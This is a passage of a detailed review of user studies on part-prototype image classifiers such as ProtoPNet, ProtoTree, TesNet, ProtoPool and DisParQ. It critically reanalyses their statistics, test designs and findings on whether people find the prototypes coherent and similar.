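ProtoPNet's scores have no common scale across photos, so the same score may be high for one photo and middling for another. Kim and colleagues therefore used Spearman's correlation, written ρ, which compares rankings instead of values. They compared the order of the prototypes by participants' mean ratings with their order by the model's scores:

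| Task | Spearman's ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Agreement | −0.52 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if ratings and scores were unrelated. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant negative correlation", which they say suggests a gap between ProtoPNet's similarity scores and people's judgments of similarity.

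The negative correlation is puzzling, because if people and the model agreed, high ratings would go with high scores. The conclusion makes sense only if one of the two quantities is ordered in reverse. That is probably the model's ranking, in which the best match has position 1 and the worst has position 10. If people agreed with the model, their ratings would fall as the position number rose, and the correlation would be negative. On this reading, both results suggest agreement, but the evidence may not be strong enough to establish it.

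This is a reconstruction. Kim and colleagues do not spell out the direction of the rankings in the text or in the caption of their plot, and the README of Kim and colleagues' code lists no script for the analysis. They don't state the number of data points either, but the correlations and p-values together reveal it. For $n$ data points, the usual approximation converts a correlation into

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

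and reads the p-value from the t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The next table gives the p-values for three values of $n$.

| Data points | p-value for ρ = −0.25 | p-value for ρ = −0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The two published values are consistent with each other only if they were calculated from ten data points. ProtoPNet starts with ten prototypes per species, so each point may well be the average rating participants gave to the prototypes at one position in the model's ranking. That would also explain the negative sign. But each study also had ten sets of photos, so the number of points alone isn't enough to tell what they represent.

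With ten points, a correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the true correlation were −0.5, a test of this size would find it significant only about three times in ten. The first version of the paper uses a much stricter threshold, p < 0.001, which would require a correlation of about 0.87. Taken at face value, the result for the agreement task is consistent with anything from slight disagreement with the model to very close agreement. The test therefore shows neither that people and ProtoPNet agree nor that they disagree.

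If the points are positions in the ranking, however, the averages are evidence against a strong link. Participants in the agreement task gave roughly 4,000 ratings, so each average would come from about 400 of them and vary little by chance. If people had closely followed the model's order, the averages would have fallen at nearly every step from the first position to the last, and the correlation would have been close to −1. The results fit a weak or moderate link better than a strong one or none. Even that link may be partly due to the order of the pairs, since the correlation was stronger in the task whose example screen listed the best matches first.

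The choice of pairs may also have hidden some agreement. In both tasks, participants rated only prototypes of species that the model ranked at or near the top among 200. People and the model might agree that a gull's head looks nothing like a sparrow's and still rank ten patches of the same sparrow differently. ProtoTree's participants rated both prototypes that the model had found present and ones it had found absent, so the 0.06 covers a wider range of similarity and deserves more weight than the ProtoPNet figures.

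Kim and colleagues write on their workshop poster that the models' notion of similarity "sometimes doesn't align" with that of people. This milder wording fits the evidence for ProtoPNet better than the paper's claim of a gap.

### Whether the ratings measure what people saw

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object to HIVE's ratings on several grounds. They argue that graded scales are unreliable when people interpret the options differently, since one person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "somewhat not similar".

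The ratings do contain information, though. In both ProtoPNet tasks, participants rated prototypes of the species they thought correct 2.9 on average. They rated prototypes of species they thought incorrect 2.0 in the agreement task and 2.1 in the distinction task. Random clicking would not have produced a gap of almost a full point.

The objection about boxes is harder to answer. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the network responded to the background, but the box on the display also enclosed parts of the subject. A participant who rates such a pair compares two bird parts that contributed little to the match. Some of the mismatch between ratings and scores may therefore come from the boxes and not from how the network measures similarity. The same boxes would mislead users of the original display, but a better outline would solve the problem without changing the network.

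They also criticise HIVE for dividing the prototypes by species and for hiding the scores, although the ratings would have meant little if participants had seen the scores. The Carleton team later ran its own similarity experiment.

### The same rule, a different answer

Kim and colleagues take the gap between 2.9 and about 2.0 as a sign that participants understood how the model reasons, because participants chose the species whose prototypes looked most like the bird in the photo. ProtoPNet chooses a species in much the same way, except that it adds up its own scores. The ratings fit this interpretation but do not prove it, because a participant may have decided from the whole bird that the photo showed Species 2 and then rated all of that species' patches generously.

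This interpretation is doubtful for ProtoTree. Participants gave an average similarity rating of 2.4 to the prototypes behind predictions they accepted and 2.0 to those behind predictions they rejected. But a path through the tree may consist mostly of decisions that a prototype is absent, and such a decision is correct when the two patches look different. On the example screen with nine decisions, someone who agreed with the model completely would have given eight of the pairs a low rating and still accepted the prediction. Participants who accepted predictions because the patches looked alike were applying ProtoPNet's rule to a model that works differently, which may be another reason ProtoTree did badly in the agreement task.

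Even with ProtoPNet, a person can follow the rule faithfully and reach a different answer. Take again the invented example of species A and B, with the scores from the model and ratings from an imaginary participant who sees the patches but not the scores:

| Pair | Model's score | Participant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 3.04 | 3 |
| Wing of A | 1.61 | 2 |
| Head of B | 0.98 | 2 |
| Wing of B | 2.04 | 4 |
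| **Total for A** | **4.65** | **5** |
| **Total for B** | **3.02** | **6** |

The model predicts A and the participant picks B, although both added up similarities and chose the larger total. They largely agree about the patches, and the rank correlation between the two columns of four values is 0.74, higher than any HIVE found. Both rank the same two pairs highest, but in the opposite order, which is enough to change the answer. Such small differences matter most in the distinction task, where the choice is between closely matched species.

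The number of prototypes can have the same effect. After the researchers removed 331 of them, some species had more prototypes left than others. ProtoPNet adds up the scores, so each extra prototype usually raises its species' total. A person judging how well the patches match overall is more likely to form something like an average, which does not rise just because there are more prototypes.

The participant in the example disagreed with the model about two patches, and so rejected a correct prediction if the bird is an A but caught an error if it is a B. A person who judged similarity exactly as the network does, and followed the same rule, would always choose the same species as the network and never catch an error. The equivalence that Hoffmann and colleagues ask for would therefore let people understand the model's decision but would not help them notice when it is wrong. To notice errors,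 people have to disagree with the model about the matches, and do so more often when its prediction is wrong.

HIVE provides little evidence on whether disagreeing with the model about similarity helps people catch its mistakes. In the distinction task, ProtoPNet had classified every photo correctly, so disagreeing with it could only lower participants' accuracy. The agreement task included wrong predictions, but Kim and colleagues break down the similarity ratings by participants' choices, not by whether the model was right. The paper therefore doesn't show whether individual matches looked less convincing when the prediction was wrong.

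## Three tests of six prototype methods: the Carleton study of 2023

HIVE covered only two part-prototype networks, and researchers had published several more by 2023. Davoodi and colleagues, most of them at Carleton University in Canada, tested six such networks with Mechanical Turk workers and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in December 2023. They ran three experiments. In the first, workers judged whether prototypes showed a relevant part of the subject. In the second, they judged whether the region a network matched to a prototype looked like that prototype. In the third, they tried to work out the model's prediction from its explanation.

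### The methods, the photos and the workers

The six networks are ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four variants of ProtoPNet. The team added ACE, which isn't a classifier, as a baseline.

| Method | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Deformable ProtoPNet | A prototype consists of small pieces that can shift relative to one another |
| SPARROW | Extra training terms keep prototypes distinct from one another and narrow what each one covers |
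| TesNet | Training makes the prototypes of a class point in unrelated directions, so that each should capture a different feature |
| ProtoPool | Classes share prototypes from a common pool |
| ACE | Cuts photos into segments and groups the segments that an ordinary network encodes in similar ways |

The team trained these methods on CUB, Stanford Cars (photos of 196 car models) and seven classes from ImageNet: big cats, wild cats, domestic cats, foxes, wolves, collies and Swiss mountain dogs. Workers only had to know what a car is, not tell one model from another.

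All the classifiers used the same underlying network, ResNet-18, which makes them easier to compare than the four models in HIVE. The team aimed to train each to classify at least 70% of the test photos correctly, or 90% for the ImageNet classes, but ProtoPool reached only 49.53% on the car photos. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, had reported 89.3% for ProtoPool on the same dataset with a larger network. The Carleton results pool all three datasets, so it is unclear how much this weak model lowered ProtoPool's scores.

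The team used 501 photos for the explanations, taking the first in each class's folder for the birds and cars and the first 15 for each ImageNet class.

Davoodi and colleagues also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with an outline around the area where the heatmap exceeds 70%, because the rectangles can include areas that the network did not match. The workers therefore judged a more accurate, and probably less flattering, display than the one ProtoPNet's users normally see.

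Workers had to answer all seven items of a qualification test correctly to take part in the quality and similarity tests. Someone guessing between two options would pass about once in 128 attempts. Each batch of ten comparisons also contained two items with known answers, and the team excluded workers who failed them. HIVE had relied on workers' past approval rates and had no such checks.

Strict screening keeps out careless workers but also people who disagree with the researchers about what a good patch is, so the results describe people who share the researchers' view of the clear cases. The article gives the number of comparisons but not the number of workers.

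### Do the prototypes show a relevant part?

In the quality test, workers saw two training photos side by side, each with a patch outlined as a prototype from a different method, and picked the better patch. According to the instructions, a good patch contains "relevant and identifying regions/parts of the subject ...". Workers were to imagine someone pointing to the patch and saying that the photo shows a bird, a car or a lion because of this part.

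A forced choice can only rank the methods, because workers must pick one patch even when both are bad. The team therefore ran a second version with new pairs and two more answers, "Both" and "None". The workers made 1,104 comparisons in the first version and 1,304 in the second.

| Method | Preferred in a forced choice | Acceptable when "Both" and "None" were options |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26% | 95.18% |
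| ProtoTree | 63.64% | 89.56% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65% | 65.50% |
| ProtoPool | 47.41% | 61.11% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04% | 60.26% |
| ACE | 37.64% | 53.25% |
| SPARROW | 38.69% | 51.79% |

The article also breaks the second column down by pairs of methods, and those percentages let readers calculate the number of judgments behind each figure. Workers accepted 336 of 353 prototypes from TesNet, 262 of 400 from ProtoPNet and 217 of 419 from SPARROW. Chance could explain the five-point gap between ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, but not the lead of TesNet and ProtoTree over the other methods.

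Workers accepted 75% of Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes when they appeared next to SPARROW's, but only 37% when they appeared next to ACE's. If workers had judged each prototype on its own, the two figures should have been close. Either the neighbouring patch influenced them, or many of the answers came from several people judging the same few prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues describe the acceptance rates as consistent across the pairings, which overstates their consistency.

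The standard in this test is also low. A patch passes if it shows that the photo is of a bird, and almost any bird's head does that. The green leaf that separated catbirds from terns in one of Nauta and colleagues' trees would fail. But a head that looks the same in 20 species would pass, even though it wouldn't help a person tell them apart. TesNet's 95% means that its prototypes nearly always lie on the subject, whether or not they show what distinguishes one class from another.

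ProtoPNet's 65.5% is a poor result by that standard. If that rate held for every class, three or four of each class's ten prototypes would be unacceptable. The car photos may have contributed to the low score, because they had more background for a prototype to fall on. The team cropped the bird photos to the bird, as Chen and colleagues had done, but left the car photos whole because it had no data on where the cars were.

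The article offers a reason for each method's result. SPARROW's training pulls prototypes towards patches that occur often, which are frequently background. Deformable ProtoPNet's pieces are so small that they contain little information. These reasons are plausible, but the team didn't test them, and two of them conflict. According to the article, ProtoTree has good prototypes because it has few and can't waste any, whereas ProtoPool's are too broad because it has few and shares them between classes. ProtoTree's classes share prototypes too, so the number of prototypes can't be the whole explanation.

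The result for ProtoPool also contradicts the user study by Rymarczyk and colleagues, which found that ProtoPool's prototypes capture more salient features than those of competing methods. The model's weak performance on the car photos may partly explain the difference.

### Do the matched regions look alike?

The similarity test used the same format, but each option was a pair of images, one showing a prototype and the other the region of a new photo that the network had matched to it. The researchers chose the prototypes that mattered most for classifying the photo, because less important ones might have no counterpart in it. For ACE, they paired two patches from the same group. Workers made 1,156 comparisons in the forced-choice version and 1,984 in the version with "Both" and "None" options.

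| Method | Preferred in a forced choice | Similar when "Both" and "None" were options |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 71.88% | 42.98% |
| ProtoPNet | 64.47% | 40.41% |
| ProtoTree | 51.93% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPool | 48.25% | 31.71% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.12% | 35.03% |
| SPARROW | 43.89% | 36.74% |
| ACE | 22.63% | 30.56% |

Even for the best method, workers found fewer than half of the matches similar. They were rating the matches that carried the most weight, so prototypes that hardly affected the decision can't explain the low figures. Davoodi and colleagues call this dissimilarity the main problem they found and say it affected all the models to some degree.

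TesNet's lead over ProtoPNet could easily be due to chance. Workers accepted 245 of 570 matches from TesNet and 217 of 537 from ProtoPNet. When they had to choose directly between a match from each, they split almost evenly, with 50.38% preferring ProtoPNet's.

The Carleton results are better evidence of a mismatch between people and networks than HIVE's correlations, because the Carleton team asked people directly whether the patches looked alike and collected hundreds of answers per method. HIVE's correlations for ProtoPNet seem to be based on ten data points.

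The exact level is less certain, because it depends on how strictly workers judged similarity. The instructions described the extremes, such as a face matched with paws on one side and regions that are "visually and conceptually very similar" on the other. Workers had to judge everything in between for themselves. When they had to choose between a match from TesNet and one from ACE, they preferred TesNet's 87% of the time. But when they could also answer "None", they accepted only 36% of TesNet's matches in this pairing and 26% of ACE's. Evidently they often preferred one match but counted neither as similar. A more lenient instruction would have raised all the figures.

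The test also lacks a baseline of random pairs. Two random patches from birds of the same species would sometimes look alike, and without knowing how often that happens, we can't say how much of ProtoPNet's 40% comes from the matching. ACE is only a rough substitute, since it groups patches by its own similarity measure.

### Why good prototypes can have poor matches

Workers accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes but only 43% of its matches, and for ProtoTree the figures were 90% and 35%. The quality test concerns one patch in a training photo. A match also depends on the new photo, and the network always reports a match. ProtoPNet picks whichever of the new photo's 49 regions is most similar to the prototype, even if the similarity is low. If a prototype shows a bird's feet and the bird in the new photo is swimming, the network still returns the region most similar to feet.

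Davoodi and colleagues explain that this doesn't harm the classifier. A network gets the answer right as long as the photo is closer to the prototypes of the correct class than to those of the other classes, even if it isn't close to any of them.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula shows how this works. Suppose that the closest region in a photo lies at a squared distance of 2 from a prototype of species A, and that the closest region to a prototype of species B lies at a squared distance of 4. Leaving out the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, the scores are

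$$s_A = \log\frac{2+1}{2} \approx 0.41, \qquad s_B = \log\frac{4+1}{4} \approx 0.22$$

Both matches are poor compared with the invented example at the start, where the head of A had a squared distance of 0.05 and a score of 3.04. But A still leads by about 0.18. If each species has ten prototypes and all of them match this badly, the lead grows to 1.8 points, and the network predicts A with a probability of about 86%. A person looking at the ten pairs would see only poor matches behind a fairly confident prediction that might well be right.

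While preparing the experiments, the team found that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the ImageNet classes with only seven prototypes, one per class, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

A second possible cause, which Hoffmann and colleagues had pointed out, is that two patches can be close together in the network's feature space and still look different to people. More prototypes might help with distant matches, but not with a measure of similarity that people don't share. The Carleton study can't separate the two causes, because the article doesn't compare the workers' answers with the distances.

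Davoodi and colleagues draw practical advice from the case of the seven prototypes. A person could remember a very small set and so understand the whole model, but the matches would be poor. With more prototypes, one is more likely to resemble the photo closely. Once there are too many to remember, adding more adds little burden for the user, since nobody can survey 100 prototypes any better than 1,000. But networks tend to learn duplicates, so the gains shrink, and the team recommends tracking how many prototypes are distinct.

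Their results fit this advice only loosely. ProtoTree and ProtoPool, which use about 200 prototypes on CUB, scored lower on similarity than ProtoPNet and TesNet, which use about ten times as many. But the four networks also differ in other ways, and the team ran no human-subject test that varied the number of prototypes within one method.

### Guessing what the model predicted

The simulation task covered five networks and left out ACE and ProtoTree. Workers saw a photo and the ten prototypes with the highest similarity scores, in order, each next to the region it matched. Every prototype had a class label, such as a species number, and a relative confidence, which was its similarity score as a percentage of the highest score. Workers then named the class they thought the model had predicted.

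Because ten prototypes are not always enough to reproduce a model's decision, the researchers had the model classify each photo again using only its ten highest-scoring prototypes. They kept the photo only if the prediction stayed the same, whether it was right or wrong. This left 607 explanations.

| Network | Workers named the model's prediction |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 92.86% |
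| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 85.40% |
| ProtoPool | 48.77% |

Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people generally seem to understand the principles behind every network's decisions except ProtoPool's. However, the workers could have reached these scores without understanding the pictures or even looking at them. The next table shows an invented display, sorted by class.

| Class label | Prototypes among the ten | Relative confidences (%) | Sum |
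|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 100, 93, 85, 81, 74, 70 | 503 |
| 42 | 3 | 90, 77, 66 | 233 |
| 108 | 1 | 72 | 72 |

A worker can find the answer by noticing that label 17 appears six times or by adding up the confidences for each label. For ProtoPNet, adding them up is nearly the model's own calculation from these ten prototypes, since each prototype counts almost only towards its own class. Dividing all the scores by the highest one doesn't change which class has the largest total. The researchers had kept only photos for which the prediction from the ten prototypes matched the full model's.

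The instructions encouraged this approach. Workers read that the AI chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are, and that they should look at the class numbers. They also read that they would get a reward only if they did sufficiently better than chance, which gave them a reason to use the quickest reliable method.

Hase and Bansal warned in 2020 that an explanation in a simulation test must not reveal the answer, and this one nearly does. A control group that saw the labels and percentages without any photos would have been an easy check. If those workers had also scored about 96%, the photos would have contributed nothing.

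HIVE's distinction task for ProtoPNet allows a rough comparison. The model had classified every photo in it correctly, so the true species was always the model's prediction. Participants saw the matched patches without scores and were right 54.5% of the time. The two studies used different models, photos and workers, and HIVE's participants were given about 30 pairs per photo instead of ten. But the difference in accuracy is so large that the labels and confidences probably account for much of it.

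### Why ProtoPool did badly

ProtoPool's classes share prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues used a pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species and gave each species up to ten. If every species uses all ten, each prototype belongs to about ten species on average.

The Carleton display listed only three classes for each ProtoPool prototype. On CUB, a typical prototype supports ten classes, so roughly seven would be missing, and the predicted class could be one of them. A worker counting labels would be using an incomplete list. Some of ProtoPool's low score therefore comes from the display and not from the model, though a full list of ten species beside each of ten prototypes might have been just as hard to use.

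ProtoPool also spreads its decisions over many prototypes. On CUB, only 12% of its predictions stayed the same when the model could use just its ten highest-scoring prototypes, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202 prototypes. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their predictions with ten. The workers therefore saw only the 12% of ProtoPool's bird predictions that ten prototypes can account for, and even those were hard to guess. Ten prototypes could not have faithfully explained the other 88%. This finding about ProtoPool doesn't depend on the workers and is the most solid part of the experiment.

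It also shows a drawback of having few prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues argue that ProtoPool's small pool makes it more interpretable, because users struggle with ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. But a user who wants to understand one decision needs to know how many prototypes went into it, and by that measure ProtoPool is harder to follow than ProtoPNet.

### Following a prediction is not checking it

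None of the three experiments had people judge whether a prediction was correct. The quality test involved no predictions, and the similarity test concerned one match at a time. In the simulation task, workers got a point for naming the model's answer, so when the model was wrong, naming the true species got them no point.

ProtoPNet's 96% in the simulation task is therefore compatible with the 60% of correct judgments in HIVE's agreement task. A person who always names the model's prediction is right about the bird exactly as often as the model, but has no way of telling which answers are wrong. HIVE's participants had shown the same gap between predicting the model's answer and recognizing its errors when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on misclassified photos.

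Simulation is still useful for other purposes. A developer who wants to know why a network confuses two sparrows must be able to trace how it reached its answer, and ProtoPool's users evidently could not. But a user deciding whether to believe the answer needs a sign that differs between right and wrong predictions. In ProtoPNet's display, that sign could be the top class's lead over the next or how good the matches look. The similarity test is discouraging about the second, because workers rejected about 60% of ProtoPNet's most important matches. If poor matches are common even when the model is right, they are a weak warning that it is wrong. The article doesn't report the similarity answers separately for right and wrong predictions, so we don't know how weak, though the team has published its anonymised data.

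### The objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues present their study as a more robust replacement for HIVE and list several faults in the earlier work. Two of these faults, the graded rating scales and the misleading rectangles, mainly concern the similarity ratings, while the others extend beyond them.

The Carleton researchers call HIVE small because it tested two part-prototype networks on a single dataset. That is accurate for its prototype tests, but HIVE also compared the networks with heatmap methods, which the Carleton study leaves out, and it recruited 250 people for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alone.

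The Carleton team also complains that HIVE used class labels to measure prototype quality, although nothing indicated that participants knew the fine differences between 200 kinds of birds. If the complaint is that participants needed to know the species, it is mistaken, because Kim and colleagues hid the names, as the Carleton team did in its own simulation task.

Kim and colleagues used HIVE's accuracy figures to measure whether explanations help people decide, and for that purpose a clear prototype that doesn't help should count as a failure. The complaint is fairer if the figures are taken as a measure of how clear the prototypes are. The right answer in HIVE is a species, so a participant might find every prototype clear and still fail because two sparrows look the same.

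Davoodi and colleagues also say that HIVE assumes each part of an explanation is interpretable by itself. HIVE's participants never had to say whether a prototype showed anything recognisable, so a low similarity rating could mean either that the two patches differ or that the prototype is an unrecognisable piece of background. The Carleton quality test fills this gap and is the study's clearest improvement on HIVE.

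The most substantial objection is that HIVE doesn't follow the model's own process, because it groups the prototypes by class and hides the scores. The objection to grouping is wrong for ProtoPNet, which adds up its evidence class by class. It would be right for ProtoPool, which HIVE didn't test. The objection to hiding the scores is right, since without them participants could not tell how much each match counted.

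The Carleton simulation task has the opposite problem, because the scores and labels almost reveal the answer. This happens only when participants are asked what the model predicted. In an agreement task, researchers could show every score and weight without giving the answer away, because the scores determine the prediction but not whether it is right. Neither team ran that version, although it would test the explanation that Chen and colleagues actually proposed.

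Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the simulation task for two reasons. The first is sound, since a tree has no list of top ten prototypes to add up. The second is their claim that HIVE's tests are adequate for ProtoTree and had found its tree structure "interpretable by humans". HIVE did not find this. Its participants could follow the toy tree that sorts fruit but did poorly on ProtoTree itself.

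## Whether people recognise a part in a prototype: coherence studies from 2023 to 2026

When Davoodi and colleagues tested the quality of prototypes, workers judged each prototype from a single patch. One patch may show a recognisable part, such as a bird's white neck, without making clear whether the network responds to the neck, the colour white or an edge against dark water. People can narrow this down if they see other patches that activate the same prototype, and several newer networks display each prototype as a row of such patches. For these networks, coherence also means that every patch in the row shows the same part.

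Several other teams have asked people about coherence since 2023, and most of them tested their own methods.

### Naming a class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with a task based on the game "Guess who?". They work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, and had not developed either network. They reasoned that if prototypes show what is typical of a class, a person who sees only the prototypes should be able to name the class.

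The team trained both networks on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 classes that are easy to tell apart. ProtoPNet classified 97.0% of the test photos correctly and ProtoTree 91.8%. The user study used ten of these classes: airliner, ambulance, dragonfly, grand piano, mosque, pillow, snowmobile, soccer ball, tank and toaster. The team avoided birds because users would have needed expert knowledge.

Fifteen users took part in two experiments. In one, they saw prototypes and chose which of ten classes each belonged to, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the other, they saw each prototype with its class name and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the prototype was useful for identifying the class, and whether its concept was "somehow repeating and redundant".

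| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Users named the right class | 98% | 55% |
| Prototypes that every user found useful | 27% | 20% |

Users could name nearly every class from ProtoPNet's prototypes, although they agreed on the usefulness of only about a quarter of the prototypes. A user naming a class sees all its prototypes together, and one good prototype is enough. For example, two of ProtoPNet's ten snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle, three show skis and three show background, and a user who recognises the vehicle can ignore the other eight.

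As a rough calculation, suppose that 27% of all prototypes are useful and that they are spread at random across classes with ten prototypes each. The chance that a class has no useful prototype is then 0.73^10, or about 4%, so about 96% of classes have at least one. The ten classes also have little in common, so even a vague hint can rule out most of them.

The 27% is also a strict count, because it includes only prototypes that all 15 users called useful. If each user independently had a 90% chance of calling a prototype useful, all 15 would do so only about 21% of the time. The other 73% of the prototypes were therefore not necessarily useless. The Carleton team's 65.5% for ProtoPNet is a share of individual judgments, so the two percentages are not comparable.

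ProtoTree's 55% is well above chance, but its prototypes suit this game badly. Many classes share them, and those near the top of the tree only separate broad groups. Looking at the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile", the researchers would almost have guessed an airplane until they reached the last one, which contained snow. A poor score in the game shows that a path is hard to sum up as a class, but people may still recognise each prototype on it.

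The game has the opposite weakness for ProtoPNet, because a prototype that shows a whole snowmobile makes the class easy to name without isolating a part or showing the user which features the network relies on. The 98% result is evidence that ProtoPNet's prototypes come from the right objects, but it provides little evidence about whether they show specific parts.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues point out a flaw in their own question about redundancy. Users may mark a prototype that shows a patch of grey background as non-redundant, either because no other prototype shows the same thing or because there is nothing in it to repeat. They would give the same answer for a prototype that shows a new and informative part. The paper reports that users marked 15% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20.6% of ProtoTree's as non-redundant, but these figures include both distinct parts and meaningless patches.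 A third answer, such as "shows nothing recognisable", would have separated the two.

The researchers had asked about redundancy because they saw it in the bird networks, where five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe show its neck. But the study tested this on everyday objects, whose prototypes are more varied, so redundancy was less of a problem there.

### Rating a row of patches and finding its match

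In October 2026, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues reported in *DisParQ* a study with 120 participants. DisParQ is their own method. It describes a photo with at most 16 of 1,024 learned prototypes and assigns every location in the photo to exactly one of them. It learns the prototypes without class labels and doesn't add up similarity scores for each class, so it is related to part-prototype networks but isn't a standard example of one.

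They compared it with two other methods. One, PIP-Net, is a part-prototype network in which classes share prototypes. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) describe a "semantic gap" between the network's measure of similarity and people's. They suspect it comes mainly from training that encourages interpretability only within each class. The other method, CFM, finds concepts in particular regions of a photo and names them from a vocabulary.

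Pardyl and colleagues recruited native English speakers aged 18 to 64 through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small tasks, and replaced the 4% who answered inconsistently. Each participant answered 42 questions, half ratings and half retrieval, in a median time of just under nine minutes. The prototypes came from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet, a collection of varied ImageNet photos with outlines of 40 kinds of parts.

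For each rating, participants saw the patches that activated one prototype most strongly and judged "how clearly do all images show the same visual feature" on a scale from 1 (not consistent at all) to 5 (fully consistent). The instructions said there were no right or wrong answers.

The retrieval question did have a right answer. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers drew a random test photo and took one of the four prototypes that mattered most for the model's prediction.
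2. On the left of the screen, participants saw the patches that activated this prototype most strongly.
3. On the right, they saw a new photo with four lettered regions, all of which the model had identified.
4. They answered the question "Which region of the image on the right does this concept correspond to?" by choosing a letter or "None of the above".
5. An answer was correct if it named the region where the model had located the prototype.

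With five options, guessing at random gives 20% correct answers on average. A participant who guesses but never chooses "None of the above" averages 25%, which the researchers used as the chance level. The next table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | All | CUB | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
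| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

Participants did much better than chance with every method. DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net was significant overall and on both Cars and PartImageNet. On CUB, the two methods differed by only four correct answers out of 280 each. The paper's main text gives 53% for CFM, but its appendix gives 51.5%.

### Why the retrieval test adds to the ratings

Participants also gave DisParQ's prototypes the highest consistency ratings overall, but its advantage appeared on different datasets in the ratings than in the retrieval test. On CUB, participants rated DisParQ significantly above both rivals, and the gap was larger than on the other two datasets. Yet they found PIP-Net's concepts in new bird photos about as often as DisParQ's. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods similarly low, but DisParQ led PIP-Net by 16 points in the retrieval test.

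Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge on PartImageNet because its photos are so diverse, which is plausible. A row showing the legs of a dog, a lizard and a bird may not look very consistent, but it can still help a person find the leg of a cow. People would rate a row of nearly identical sparrow heads as highly consistent, but it would help them less if two of the lettered regions in the new photo were both on the head.

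A rating records only a person's impression of the row. It depends on what that person counts as consistent, and it can't show whether the network detects the feature the person sees. Someone may see a perfectly consistent row of heads while the network has learned a pattern of dark spots that happens to occur on heads. If the network then finds that pattern on a wing, a participant answering the retrieval question will pick the head and get the answer wrong. The retrieval question therefore tests at once whether people form a clear idea of the prototype and whether the network applies it as they expect.

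This makes a low retrieval score harder to interpret than a low rating. The lettered regions add to the difficulty because they come from the model under test. DisParQ assigns each location to a single prototype, so its regions can't overlap, but the other methods' regions can. A participant who understands one of PIP-Net's concepts may have to choose between two regions that share half of a bird's head. Some of DisParQ's lead may come from this difference in layout rather than from clearer prototypes. The comparison would be fairer if the four regions didn't overlap for any method.

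The number of prototypes limits the result more than the number of people does. The survey had three versions with different prototypes, and 40 people completed each one. Each version had seven prototypes per method for each type of question, or 21 per method in total and only seven per dataset. The significance tests treat only the participants as a random sample, so they show that other people would probably also do better with these DisParQ prototypes than with these PIP-Net prototypes. It is less certain that DisParQ would keep its lead with another 21 prototypes per method.

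Pardyl and colleagues were testing their own method, DisParQ, so their precautions matter. They used the same photos for every method, displayed all prototypes in the same way, hid the names of the methods and shuffled the questions. They also chose the photos at random, so they could not pick the rows that looked best. The choices that could still favour DisParQ are which rival methods they included, which versions of those methods they used and how they designed the questions.

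Other designers of prototype methods have measured coherence through ratings or rankings. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT and reports a study in which participants saw explanations for ten random bird photos, then ranked ProtoViT, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet by the coherence of their prototypes. ProtoViT ranked highest. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated a row's coherence from 1 to 5, though a separate question tested whether they could use the prototypes to classify images.

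Studies of other concept-based models use more tests with right answers. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users had to find which of five images didn't belong to a concept, and to pick a further image that did. They also had to name concepts in one or two words, or write "no pattern" if they couldn't. The naming task would suit prototypes particularly well, since people who recognise the same part should write similar words.

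### Prototypes that mix several concepts

In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether a prototype combined different things, such as a bird's head and its wing. The study tested their method, YoursProtoP, which lets users split such a prototype of a PIP-Net into two. Three of the researchers, Adam Wróbel, Bartosz Zieliński and Dawid Rymarczyk, also later worked on DisParQ.

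The team recruited 54 people through Prolific, another online platform for paid studies, and assigned 18 to each of three datasets: CUB, Stanford Cars and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Participants judged ten prototypes, each displayed as a set of patches. The team asked them whether they could split the patches into at least two distinct groups, and told them that a prototype was inconsistent if they could.

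Participants who called a prototype inconsistent then sorted its patches into concept A, concept B or "something else", and the software split the prototype accordingly. At the end, participants saw the original set of patches above each of the two new sets and said which of the two was more consistent.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before the split | New set judged more consistent | Participants' agreement on the sorting |
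|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

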